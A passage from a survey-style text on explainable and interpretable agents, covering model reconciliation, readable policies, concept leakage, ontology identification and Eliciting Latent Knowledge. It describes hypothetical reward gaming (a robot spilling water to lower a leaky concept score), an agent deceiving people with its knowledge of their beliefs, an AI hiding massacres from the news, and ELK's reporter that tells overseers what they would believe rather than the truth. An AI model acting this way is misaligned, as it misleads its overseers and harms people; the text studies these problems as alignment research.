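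This is a *contrastive* explanation, an answer to a question of the form "why this and not that?" Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, build a general method on the idea, called *model reconciliation*. Let $M^R$ be the robot's model and $M^R_h$ the model that a person thinks the robot has. The robot's plan $\pi$ puzzles the person if it is the best plan in $M^R$ but not in $M^R_h$. An explanation is a set of corrections $E$ that makes the plan the best one, or equal best, in the person's model too:

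$$C(\pi,\, M^R_h + E) = C^*(M^R_h + E)$$

$C(\pi, M)$ is the cost of plan $\pi$ in model $M$, and $C^*(M)$ is the lowest cost of any plan that reaches the goal in $M$.

Their main example is a Fetch robot, a wheeled base with an arm, which has to carry a block to another location. It picks up the block, tucks in its arm, drives, and puts the block down. A person who does not know that the robot can topple with its arm out would skip the tucking. The smallest explanation that resolves this mismatch is the single fact that driving requires a tucked arm.

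A small explanation can stop working when the person learns more. Driving also requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm lowers the torso automatically. If the person learns about the requirement but not the automatic lowering, they will expect the robot to crouch as a separate step, and its plan will look wrong again. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore define a stronger kind of explanation that no further correction can overturn. Here it tells the person that driving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it. But if crouching and tucking have the same cost, these two facts make them look equally good, so the person can accept the robot's plan without being able to predict it.

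Finding the smallest explanation can take a lot of computation. If the two models differ in 20 places, more than a million sets of corrections are possible, and the system may have to check whether each one makes the robot's plan the best. Letting the person name the plan they expected is often easier. The explanation then only has to show that the robot's plan is at least as good as that one, although the person may then name another.

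Sreedharan and colleagues report two user studies. In the first, participants judged whether a simulated robot's route through a building was valid and optimal, and could ask for facts they were missing about the floor map. Most judged correctly. In the second, participants explained a route to someone with a different map. When they were asked to give as little information as possible, most of their explanations were the smallest sufficient ones, so the method seems close to what people do naturally. However, a person can usually find the best route on a floor map by looking at it, so these tasks are much easier than chess.

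Model reconciliation also moves the person's model toward the robot's regardless of which one is right. If the cabinet has a latch and no interlock, the robot will still cite the interlock as its reason for shutting the top drawer. Someone who knows the cabinet can object and expose the fault in the program, but someone who doesn't will probably adopt the error. Sreedharan and colleagues add that an agent could use the same knowledge of what a person believes to deceive that person.

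### When the listener cannot repeat the computation

Model reconciliation cannot explain a surprising chess move to a listener who already knows the rules and the objective. The listener's model needs no correction, so the smallest explanation is empty. The formula treats the move as fully explained because it assumes that the listener can find the best plan in any model they hold. This was the usual assumption for years. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) observed in their survey *Explicability?* that almost all related work assumed perfectly rational observers.

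The survey also separates being able to follow a plan from being able to make sense of it. A plan is *predictable* if an observer can tell how it will continue, and *explicable* if it is close to what the observer would have expected. For example, a robot with an arm that sticks out might take a detour to keep the arm away from a wall. Once it has set off, an observer can see which way it is going but not why it didn't go straight. (Roboticists often use "legible" in a narrower sense than the one used here, for behaviour that reveals the robot's goal.)

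Sreedharan and colleagues suggest several ways to help a listener who has the right model but cannot do the search. The system can explain a simplified version of the problem, or only the part of the plan that leads to an intermediate goal. It can also give an example. A player who asks why a chess program did not take a pawn might be shown a line in which taking it loses a knight three moves later. If the player had no good alternative along the way, that line answers the question. Otherwise the player has to examine the alternatives, and the number of lines grows again. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that one costly plan that includes an action does not prove that every plan with that action is costly. A systematic solution would have to predict how much reasoning an explanation requires of a particular person, and they write that the field is still far from this.

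### How people use a transparent model

People who can repeat a model's whole computation may still not notice when it goes wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple statistical model. The model was a weighted sum, so a person could do all of its arithmetic with a calculator.

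The first experiment divided 1,250 participants into five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two or eight features of each apartment and either displayed or hid its weights. The fifth had no model. All participants saw the same apartments, and every version of the model gave the same prediction for all but one of the test apartments, so differences between the groups with a model came from how the experimenters presented it.

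As expected, people who saw a model with two visible weights were the best at guessing its predictions. But they did not follow those predictions any more closely than people who saw a model with eight features and hidden weights, even though they would all have done better, on average, by copying the model.

The most worrying result came from the last apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected this error less than people who could not, even though the weights showed its cause. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to those in the rest of the United States, gave the same result.

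The two later experiments suggest that the participants had too much to look at. When people estimated the prices themselves before seeing any model, those shown the weights corrected the model's mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of visible weights almost disappeared. People who audit an agent could likewise write down what they think it should do before they read its plan, and have software flag unusual situations. Engineers would probably do better than these participants, who were members of the public doing a short online task, but they would have to deal with far more than two weights.

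Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021) had a more positive result in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*. Their algorithm queries an agent and describes its capabilities in a vocabulary the user supplies. For the hero of a simple game based on *The Legend of Zelda*, it found six capabilities, such as defeating the monster, and listed the conditions and effects of each.

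They recruited 108 people to test these descriptions, but the results come from the 84 whose answers passed a quality check. Of these, 43 read about the six capabilities, and the other 41 read about what each key on the keyboard does. All 84 then answered five questions. Each question showed two pictures of the game, and people chose a sequence of actions that leads from the first to the second. Those who had read about the capabilities answered faster on all five questions and got more of them right.

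However, the two groups chose from different lists of answers. In one question, the keyboard group had to trace sequences of about a dozen key presses, so some of the other group's advantage may come from having less to trace. The questions also asked only which sequence would work. If several would work, the agent's search and policy determine which one it uses, and the study did not test whether people could predict that choice. The study is good evidence that a description at the right level makes an agent's *model* easier to use, but weaker evidence that it makes the agent's decisions easier to predict.

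### Making the policy readable too

If the policy is the obscure part, an obvious remedy is to write it as a program too. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, the source code of various games and simulated robots as a ready-made world model. Codex read the code, wrote a policy as a Python program, then tested and revised it. The finished program chose every action without a language model or access to hidden information.

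These programs beat a standard reinforcement learning method that uses no world model on 15 of 16 tasks, usually with far less experience. In a task with a key and a locked door, Codex needed 1,789 steps of practice to reach an 80% success rate, while DreamerV3 needed 400,000. Access to the source code did not always explain these results. When Codex had only a description of each task but could still test its programs, it did worse on eight tasks, better on three and equally well on five. These are well-known public benchmarks, so the model may have learned how some of them work during training. The source code made a much larger difference in a kitchen task where Codex worked from recordings and could not test anything. With one set of recordings, its programs completed all four chores in 92% of attempts with the source code and in 3% without it.

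Many of the resulting rules are easy to read. In a simulated StarCraft II battle, a ranged Stalker retreats if an enemy melee Zealot comes within 2.8 units, or within 5.7 units for a few steps after the Stalker fires. A reader can also connect some rules to the world model. In a maze of four rooms, the source code specifies that each internal wall has exactly one opening. Once the agent has seen an opening, its program treats the rest of that wall as solid. The agent reached the goal in 28 steps on average, compared with 34 for programs written without the source code.

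A policy in this form removes much of the uncertainty about what the agent will do. Anyone can run it on a situation they choose and trace the result to particular lines, as researchers did with the Pong agent's decision tree. But the program often doesn't contain the reasons for its rules. One policy of about 20 lines wins 99% of battles in which six units face 24 enemies. On the first step, it sends each unit in a direction that depends only on the unit's number, and the code doesn't include a reason. A longer program has a rule that applies to a single soldier on the fourth step, if a teammate is standing in a particular place behind it. Codex presumably had reasons for these rules when it wrote them, but its search took place during development, and the reader sees only the result.

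Other policies are written as code but depend on data that nobody could read. For a one-legged hopping robot, Codex wrote a policy that searches 48,000 recorded examples for moments similar to the current one and calculates an action from them. Someone can understand the method in a few minutes and still be unable to predict the robot's next movement without running the policy.

Zhang and colleagues did not test whether people could understand any of these programs, but one of their experiments comes close to testing whether a skilled reader can judge a program without running it. Codex received a policy it had written for eight soldiers against nine, along with the source code, and had to adapt it to other battles in one attempt, without testing. The adapted policy won 94% of battles with ten soldiers against eleven, but 14% with five against six and none with 27 against 30. When the battle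 stayed the same but the soldiers could see further, the original policy won 98% of the time and Codex's revision only 71%. In three variants of a small maze with moving obstacles, however, the revised policies succeeded every time. Even a strong model with both the world model and the policy could not reliably predict how a large battle would go by reading them.

### At what size does a readable policy stop helping?

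Testing this with people is expensive, so some researchers have tried to score readability automatically. In 2024, Bashir and colleagues proposed a score based on having a language model explain the policy. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, object that this is too slow for large experiments. They instead convert every policy into plain Python that performs one operation after another, then measure the program's size in bytes and how long it takes to compute an action. They applied these measures to about 40,000 policies distilled from neural networks and report that the results broadly agree with earlier user studies. No type of policy offered the best balance between readability and performance on every task.

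These measures capture how much work the reader must do, but not whether the content makes sense. Replacing every variable name in a program with a short meaningless code would barely change its speed and would shrink the file, so the program would score slightly better.

Kohler and colleagues are right to measure time and size separately, because following one decision is a different task from understanding a whole policy. A decision tree with ten questions before each action can contain up to 1,023 questions. A person can check any single decision in ten steps, but to rule out bad decisions anywhere in the tree, they may have to check all 1,023 questions and work out which combinations of answers can occur.

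No study has yet found the size at which a readable policy stops helping, and that size surely depends on the reader's skill and tools. It seems to be small for people without much training. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' first two experiments, the group that saw eight weights predicted the model's output less accurately than the groups that saw no weights. The limit is much higher for understanding a single decision, because a computer can pick out the few relevant lines of the policy.

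Chess endgame databases are an extreme example of a policy that is completely open and still hard to understand. They list the correct result of every position with seven or fewer pieces, so anyone can look up a best move without search or a learned estimate. But they take up many terabytes and contain no explanations of why a move is best. A grandmaster who has just looked up a best move in one position may still be unable to find a best move in the next.

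## What goes wrong when the vocabulary of objects and predicates is mistaken or too small?

People can question an agent's decision only in terms its model contains. Suppose there is water on the kitchen floor, and the drawer robot's table records only how far out each drawer is and whether the gripper holds it. Two plans open the middle drawer, but one takes the robot through the water. Both plans leave the same values in the table, so any goal defined over those values scores them equally. Someone who asks why the robot took the wet route gets no useful answer, because the two routes are identical in the model.

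When the vocabulary is too small, it has no name for something that matters. The Atari agents with object lists had this problem in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze determines where the player can go but is not an object.

Two different things can also share a name. The false drawer under many kitchen sinks is a fixed panel with a handle. If the detector labels it a drawer, the rule that a pull moves a drawer 2 cm is wrong for that panel. A robot told to open every drawer may then pull on it until something breaks.

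Finally, a variable can encode something in addition to what its name describes. This fault is the hardest to notice because the name looks sensible and the value is usually right.

### A few named quantities and a nameless remainder

Engineers can reduce the first problem by tying part of a learned vector to quantities they already use, such as position, angle and velocity. Peper, Mao and colleagues tried this on two simple simulators in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* (2025). Cart Pole, in which a cart balances a pole, has four such quantities, and Lunar Lander has eight. Their baseline vector had 64 entries, and training tied only the first few to physical quantities, so at least 56 had no assigned meaning. Computing the physical quantities in a separate part of the network made long-range predictions of them more accurate. So did training the network to change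 its position estimate correctly when the image shifted.

In another test, they reconstructed the image from the exact physical quantities alone, using three small networks for different parts of the picture. The error was 81% higher than the baseline's in Cart Pole and 63% higher in Lunar Lander, though they call the quality comparable. The networks were smaller than the baseline's, which may explain some of the extra error. But the shape of the ground in Lunar Lander changes with each landing and is not among the eight quantities, so no network could reconstruct it from them. For the same reason, a designer could use these quantities to specify "land upright" but not "avoid the steep slope".

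### Concept leakage

A *concept bottleneck model* predicts named concepts from an image, such as whether a bird has black wings, and then predicts a label from those concepts alone. A person can read the concepts and correct any that are wrong. *Concept leakage* occurs when the numerical values of the concepts carry information that their names do not describe.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) used handwritten digits to show that a network's concept probabilities can carry information beyond the concepts themselves. They removed every 4 and 5 from the data and trained a network to output the probability that a digit was a 4 and the probability that it was a 5. The right answer was always no, so the two concepts should not help distinguish odd digits from even ones. But a second network, given only these two probabilities,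 classified digits as odd or even with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The first network had finished training before the second began, so it was never rewarded for passing on this information.

The network's probability that an image is a 4 also reflects how far the image lies from the boundary between 4s and everything else. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the network might give the 9 a probability of 0.02 and the 0 a probability of 0.0001. Both images are classified as not 4s, but the difference in probability distinguishes the 9 from the 0.

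Leakage gets worse if the list omits a concept that the task needs. In another test, the label was "yes" if at least two of three independent facts were true, but the model had concepts for only two of them. When those two disagree, which happens half the time, the label depends on the third. A network given the true values of the two facts had an AUROC of 0.875, the best possible with that information. A model that used numerical concept values reached 0.999. Each of its two concepts also encoded information about the third fact.

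*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* measures such leakage as the drop in uncertainty about the label $y$ when the numerical values $\hat c$ are added to the yes-or-no values $c$, as that 2024 paper defines it:

$$I_{\text{leakage}} = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c)$$

In the three-fact example, the two named facts leave one bit of uncertainty half the time, or 0.5 bits on average. An AUROC of 0.999 implies that the numerical values remove almost all of that uncertainty.

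Several obvious remedies failed. Mahinpei and colleagues added an unlabelled slot for the missing fact, but the slot did not reliably capture it. Making the concepts uncorrelated did not work either, because uncorrelated values can still depend on one another. Rounding each concept to yes or no removes most of the extra information, but enough rounded answers can together still describe an image in some detail. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that representing each concept by a whole vector, a popular way to improve accuracy, tends to increase leakage.

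*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should not try to remove all leakage, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete and a model that uses only the listed concepts will then be inaccurate. In a test with bird species, shortening the list harmed models that limited leakage more than those that didn't. The paper calls leakage benign if it improves predictions and people can still correct the model through its concepts. The proposed training method encourages benign leakage by requiring the model to predict accurately when all the concepts are set to their true values.

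### A goal written over a leaky concept

This defence is reasonable for a model that only makes predictions, but leakage is more dangerous when an agent acts to change a concept's value. Suppose a designer trains a reward model on people's ratings of the drawer robot's attempts, with open(middle) as its only concept. People give lower ratings when there is water on the floor. The model has no concept for water, so training may push that information into the value of open(middle):

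| Middle drawer | Floor | Value of open(middle) |
|---|---|---|
| open | dry | 0.98 |
| open | wet | 0.80 |
| shut | dry | 0.15 |
| shut | wet | 0.03 |

The reward model predicts ratings better because of the leakage. An auditor who counts any value above 0.5 as "open" will find all four rows correct.

Now another designer wants the drawer shut and reuses the concept, telling the robot to make open(middle) as low as possible. After shutting the drawer, the robot can lower the value further, from 0.15 to 0.03, by spilling water on the floor. The same information that discouraged spills under the first goal now encourages them.

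Rounding the values to 0 or 1 removes this incentive in all four rows. The incentive could return in borderline cases, for example if a barely open drawer scores 0.55 on a dry floor and 0.45 on a wet one. Rounding also discards what the model had learned about water from people's ratings. The designer needs to realize that a separate predicate, wet(floor), is missing and then add it.

### How OPINE-World finds a missing distinction

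OPINE-World, which Courtis and colleagues built to play the ARC-AGI-3 games, searches for gaps in its own vocabulary. The games come without a list of objects, so a language model writes a program that turns the pixels into objects with types, properties and relations. After every action, the system compares each object with its previous state and records which properties changed. It counts these changes separately for each combination of object type, action and context, where the context is initially the types of the neighbouring objects.

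These games are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. If the counts for one combination are mixed, the model is probably treating different situations as the same. OPINE-World measures how mixed they are with a normalized entropy:

$$\hat q_j(e) = \frac{1 + C(j,e)}{m + n_j}, \qquad \eta_j = \frac{-\sum_e \hat q_j(e)\,\log \hat q_j(e)}{\log m}$$

$C(j,e)$ is the number of times effect $e$ occurred in group $j$, $n_j$ is the total for that group, and $m$ is the number of different effects. The 1 in the numerator keeps the estimate conservative when there are few observations. $\eta_j$ is near 0 if the effect is always the same and 1 if all effects are equally likely.

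In Courtis and colleagues' example, a player tries to move right ten times and succeeds six times. The model lacks a property that records whether there is a wall to the player's right. Adding it splits the group in two:

| Group | Moved | Did not move | $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 6 | 4 | 0.98 |
| No wall to the right | 6 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Wall to the right | 0 | 4 | 0.65 |

For the first row, the estimated probabilities are 7/12 and 5/12, so $\eta$ is 0.98. After the split, the average weighted by group size is 0.59, and this remaining uncertainty is due to the small number of observations. With ten times as many attempts in the same proportions, the average after the split would fall to 0.14, but $\eta$ without the split would still be 0.97, because more experience does not make up for a missing distinction.

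The system ranks the groups by $n_j\eta_j$, so that contradictions with plenty of evidence come first, and gives the top groups to the language model, which can propose a property to split them. OPINE-World accepts a split if it lowers $\eta$ by at least 0.05 and produces a subgroup with at least three observations, 95% of which agree. The revised program must also reproduce the recorded play. To help it choose experiments, the agent receives a list of actions whose effects are still mixed or little tested.

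A mixed count, such as six moves and four failures, can have several causes, and the count alone is not enough to tell them apart. The player may have hit a wall that the model has no name for, or the model may have put sliding blocks and fixed walls under one type. The cause could also be hidden state or a mistake in matching objects between images. The system has to try a repair and check whether the counts become consistent.

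With Claude Opus 4.8, OPINE-World scored 78.4% on the 25 public games, while the language model alone scored 1.5%. Most of that difference comes from having a program, a planner and a memory. The counting method accounts for a smaller part. Without it, the system scored 20.24 points less and completed 12 games instead of 20. The largest losses came in games where the agent never discovered a mechanism it needed and repeated familiar actions instead. Random experiments did not make up for the missing counts. After 400 actions per game, a version that sometimes explored random objects had scored 39.5%, compared with 53.0% for the version without counts and 66.0% for the full system.

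Courtis and colleagues also tested a version that had to put every rule inside an object type. It predicted unseen transitions worst, because effects that involve several objects do not belong naturally to any one of them. Some runs settled early on wrong types, which were hard to correct.

The method would need changes for a world with chance in it, where an action may have mixed effects even when no property is missing. It also finds only distinctions that change what actions do. If water on the kitchen floor makes the robot's wheels slip, the counts for driving will be mixed and the system may propose a property for the spill. But it won't propose one if the robot drives through without trouble, because the counts will be consistent, even if the owner cares about the spill. The method also can't detect a misleading name, because the entropy doesn't depend on what the language model calls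 a property.

### Names that earn their place

Failed actions can also reveal a missing predicate. *SCOPE* (Zhan, Gao et al., 2026) describes a planner that builds its first list of predicates from images and revises it when an action fails. For example, the planner may discover only by trying to pick up an object that it cannot be grasped. In simple, static simulated household scenes, SCOPE completed 88.2% of tasks and an earlier system, NESYC, completed 90.1%. When the tasks kept introducing new requirements, SCOPE completed 87.6% and NESYC 56.3%.

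A system that only adds predicates will accumulate useless ones. Dai and colleagues had a language model invent predicates and actions for grid worlds, and kept those that made enough new goals achievable to justify including them. The system kept acquire_key_then_proceed and dropped pickup_object_at_position_4_2, which worked but was too specific. In one set of grid worlds, the selected library solved 47% of unfamiliar tasks, while a version that kept every reliable proposal solved 3%.

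Their method failed on a task that required placing objects next to each other. None of the training goals involved a relation between two objects, so a next-to predicate could not receive a score even if the language model proposed one. A predicate for spills could not receive a score either unless someone supplied a goal that mentioned spills.

All three systems add names to their vocabulary because the names help the agent predict, act or reach a goal. People often care about things that don't help the agent do any of these, such as a neighbour's sleep or a scratch on the floor, and they will have to add those names themselves.

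### Learning what a predicate means

Sometimes people have chosen a predicate but not defined it. In *Kangaroo*, "left of the ladder" is useful only if the player is on the same floor as the ladder. In *GRAIL*, Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026) learn such definitions. For each relation, a small neural network takes the horizontal and vertical distance between two objects and returns a truth value. Training adjusts the network to increase the game's reward, with a penalty for departing from a rough definition written by a language model. Without the penalty, they point out, nothing in the learning process prevents "left" and "right" from being swapped.

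These are the average scores in simplified games without enemies, with Claude 4 Sonnet as the language model:

| Source of the definitions | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 3,683 | 983 |
| Language model, left unchanged | 910 | 559 |
| Reward alone | 1,280 | 953 |
| Reward and language model | 3,625 | 981 |

The combination nearly matched the expert. In Kangaroo, scores rose as the learned definitions moved away from the language model's, so some departure was necessary. But the definitions can move too far. In some runs, on_ladder tended to be true near the top floor even for ladders lower down, probably because reaching the top earned a large reward. Shindo and colleagues found that faults like this usually arose when the penalty was too weak.

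This is a serious problem for reusing the predicate in a goal. A definition trained on reward can drift from "the player is on this ladder" towards "things are going well". If a designer then tells the agent to wait on the lower ladder, it may head for the top floor. Good scores do not rule this out. In the full version of Kangaroo, an agent with learned definitions had the highest average score, 8,155, but reached the joey only 0.79 times per episode, while an agent with the expert's definitions reached it 3.48 times.

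Colamonaco, Debot and Marra (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision*, use logical rules instead of a reward. Their system, DeepObjectLog, must find and identify up to three handwritten digits in an image, but it is trained with only their sum and the rules of addition. On new combinations of digits, it got 90% of the sums right, far more than the other methods they tested, but its accuracy on the digits themselves was only 65%. A network can get the sum right with the wrong digits, for example by reading 3 and 5 as 4 and 4, or by missing a zero.

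With playing cards, the labels were poker hands. If a label depends only on which cards match, a network can mistake every king for a queen and every queen for a king and still predict every label correctly, so more training on such labels won't correct it. The goal "discard the king" would then fail, although "make a pair" would still work. Colamonaco and colleagues acknowledge that their labels do not always identify the concepts that people have names for.

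### Can a person state a goal with an invented predicate?

Some invented predicates are easy to use. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, clicking a square changes its colour and sometimes the colours of nearby squares. OPINE-World defined a property called cell_brush_arity, which counts how many other squares a click changes. Probably nobody would have listed it in advance, but it takes one sentence to explain, and a person could then forbid clicks that change more than two other squares. Because the definition is a short piece of code, the person can also check that it matches the explanation.

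A predicate that is a neural network has no such definition to read. People can still test it on examples, preferably including some where the intended meaning and its likely substitutes give different results, such as a player on a low ladder. They also need to keep its meaning fixed while the agent pursues the goal. GRAIL does this by freezing its definitions before the agent trains on the full game, which also preserves any mistakes in them.

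Shindo and colleagues found the fault in on_ladder by plotting where the predicate was true, which was possible because its network has only two inputs, the horizontal and vertical distances. A predicate that depends on 64 entries of a vector can't be plotted this way, so a person who wants to use it in a goal has to rely on the examples someone thought to try.

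## Can a goal survive when the agent's concepts differ from ours or change?

Freezing a predicate's definition keeps a goal stable only while the rest of the model stays the same. Suppose OPINE-World groups fixed walls and sliding blocks under one type, "block", and a designer writes the goal "never touch a block". If the system later splits that type in two, the goal refers to a type that no longer exists, and it could cover walls, sliding blocks or both. A more capable agent might replace its entire model. The problem of finding what a goal refers to in a model that the goal's designer did not write is called *ontology identification*.

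### An agent told to make diamonds

The standard example comes from Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article in an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment. An agent with unlimited computing power has to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal seems exact because the amount of diamond can be defined as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms.

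The designers can still fail because they do not know what the world is made of. A carbon atom has six protons, protons are made of quarks, and quarks may be made of something nobody has discovered. Arbital calls this problem *unknown substrate*. In *unknown representation*, the designers know exactly what diamond is but cannot find it in the agent's model. Solving one problem does not solve the other, because a complete theory of physics would not help them locate the agent's concept of carbon, and a perfect tool for reading the agent's model would not settle what the goal should mean if the physics turned out to be wrong.

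AIXI, the idealized agent from the earlier discussion of the delusion box, has the problem of unknown representation. It considers every program that could predict its observations. One of these programs may contain a detailed simulation of the world, but only its output has a known format, which is that of the webcam's images. There is no general rule for counting diamonds from the contents of the program's memory.

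A structured world model removes this difficulty by fixing the format. Arbital describes a hypothetical variant of AIXI, AIXI-atomic, that considers only universes made of classical atoms. Its model represents each carbon atom as the number 6 followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. The utility function counts the carbon atoms whose lists contain exactly four 6s, so the goal is easy to check.

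Then the agent sees the results of quantum experiments. None of its hypotheses contains a quantum field, so it looks for the simplest universe of classical atoms that would produce these results. That universe probably contains an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and sends the images to the webcam. According to this hypothesis, the diamonds in a jeweller's window are only data in the computer. The agent therefore tries to increase the number of diamonds outside the computer, and Arbital does not predict what it would do.

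Allowing the agent to consider quantum universes does not help if the utility function finds no 6s in them and returns zero. The agent then assigns nearly all its probability to universes where none of its actions affects its score. Its choices depend entirely on the tiny remaining probability, so it behaves as AIXI-atomic did.

A person would conclude that a carbon atom is an atom with six protons, and would keep making diamonds. Arbital calls this step *utility rebinding* and states that nobody had proposed a formula for it. Even the commonsense version requires a decision, because the old model had one kind of carbon and the new one includes carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. The old goal does not determine whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts. Arbital compares this to the moral status of chimpanzees. Someone who values people, and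 learns that minds are made of parts, has to decide how much to value an animal that has some of those parts, so translating a goal can involve a moral judgement.

The agent could ask its designers, but it would first have to find them in its new model, because "designer" is also a term from the old one. According to Arbital, the problem is also likely to arise long before an AI discovers new physics, because an agent will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds before then.

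### Matching two models by their behaviour

One method of carrying a goal across comes from de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. It applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probabilities of the next state, and a matrix $A$ gives the probabilities of each observation. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. The method looks for a map $\varphi$, which turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and a map $\psi$ in the other direction. The utility of a new state $s$ is then an average over the old states that it might correspond to:

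$$U_1(s) = \sum_{s'} \varphi(s' \mid s)\, U_0(s')$$

To choose the maps, de Blanc requires each model to simulate the other as well as possible. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting there and translating back should give nearly the same answer as predicting in the new model. The maps minimize

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \varphi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \varphi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \varphi T_1^x \psi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \psi)$$

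where $D$ adds up the KL divergences between matching columns of two matrices. (This follows the paper's description. Its printed formula has an extra factor in both terms for observations, which does not fit the sizes of the matrices.)

In de Blanc's example, an agent can step left or right in a corridor that it believes has four squares. It can tell whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. A simple search program found several different solutions, each better than any small change to it. This is the best from ten runs, with a second goal added for comparison:

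| Square in the new model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching square in the old model | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, half each | 3 | 4 |
| Utility if the goal was old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if the goal was old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The new middle square has no exact counterpart in the old model. If the agent steps right from there, it reaches new square 4. The map translates its starting position as old square 2 or 3, and one step right leads to old square 3 or 4. Translating back gives a probability of 14% for new square 3, 36% for new square 4 and 50% for new square 5. That is a poor prediction, but matching the middle square entirely to old square 2 would give a worse one for a step left. It would predict that the agent reaches the left end of the corridor, where its sensor gives a different reading.

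The original goal survives, since the agent still goes to the right-hand end. The goal of standing on old square 3 is harder to carry over. In the old corridor, that square was both third from the left and second from the right. These are different squares in the new corridor, and the map gives more weight to the second from the right. A designer who meant the third from the left would get the wrong result, and nothing in the old model could have revealed the difference.

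Two maps can also tie exactly. Suppose a coin lies in a sealed box, one action turns it over, and no sensor detects which side is up. The goal is for the coin to show heads. Even if the new model is identical to the old one, a map that swaps heads and tails has a total divergence of zero, just like the correct map. De Blanc deliberately ignores the names of states, so names cannot break the tie, and the translated goal may be the opposite of the original.

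De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models. The method also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and actions. Even a faster version would still have a problem with the coin, because matching behaviour cannot identify something that makes no difference to behaviour.

### Caring about what nobody observes

People care about things they may never observe. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) gives the example of someone who pays for their name to go on a plaque aboard a spacecraft bound for interstellar space. If an engineer leaves the name off, the customer may never find out, but they still wanted it there.

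Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, models a person as an agent who chooses the action $a$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[\,u(Z) \mid do(a)\,]$$

Here $do(a)$ means that the person takes the action rather than observing it. $Z$ stands for *latent variables*, the things in the person's model that they infer rather than observe directly, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. The inputs to $u$ are these latent variables rather than sensations, as in Hibbard's example of the dogs in the kitchen. They are also not the positions of particles, since people had values long before anyone knew about quantum fields.

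Some variables in a person's world model may not correspond to anything in the world. A person who values the happiness of ghosts wants the ghosts to actually be happy, but there are no ghosts. An AI that adopts this person's model will inherit its mistakes. If the AI uses a better model, the things the person values may be missing from it. The *pointers problem* is to work out which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to the variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" should mean.

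Obvious ways to learn someone's values run into this problem. An AI might show a person pictures from possible worlds and ask for a ranking. The person will rank worlds low if the news shows mass graves, but will not notice unreported massacres. The AI may then learn to keep massacres out of the news. If people rank the AI's actions instead, they have to foresee the consequences, and a premodern farmer could hardly have done that for genetic engineering plans. Watching what people do is also insufficient, because their choices depend on what they believe and what they can affect. How someone treats their neighbours doesn't show how much they value the happiness of strangers they will never influence.

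A review published under Wentworth's essay suggests treating the person's model as a sketch that leaves most details open. Every detailed hypothesis about the world comes with a map $\iota$ from its states to those of the sketch, and the reward in state $s$ is $r(\iota(s))$. For the cabinet, the sketch might distinguish only open and shut drawers, while the hypotheses add rails, atoms or quantum fields. This map resembles de Blanc's but is built into each hypothesis from the start. The approach could avoid AIXI-atomic's mistake if the sketch is loose enough for a quantum universe to be one way of filling it in. But a neural network trained on video does not come with such a map, so somebody still has to find one.

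### A reporter that predicts the wrong thing

Perhaps another network could learn to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a technical report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu for the Alignment Research Center, examines this idea and describes learning the map as the core difficulty. The network, called a *reporter*, reads the internal state of the AI's world model and answers questions in ordinary language.

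For the drawer robot, the trainers might ask whether the middle drawer is open and reward the reporter for correct answers. They hope to get a *direct translator*, which finds the part of the model that tracks the drawer and reports what it contains. They may instead get a *human simulator*, which works out what a person looking at the camera images would believe. Suppose the robot's model keeps track of everything correctly, including a perfect photograph of an open drawer that hides the real one from the camera:

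| Scene | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label from a person who sees only the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer open, clear view | open | open | open |
| Drawer shut, clear view | shut | shut | shut |
| Drawer shut, photograph in front of the camera | shut | open | open |

The first two scenes do not distinguish between the reporters. If the third is in the training data, it favours the human simulator. The trainers could check the actual drawer and correct the label, but the method is supposed to help in situations that people cannot check.

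The human simulator may also be easier to learn. ARC's *ELK prize results* considers cases where it is much simpler and faster than the direct translator. One contest proposal was to reward reporters whose answers depend more strongly on the model's internal state. But a reporter could meet this requirement by using the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible given the images, then answering as if that situation were real. Its answers would vary with the state without revealing what the model had inferred about the drawer.

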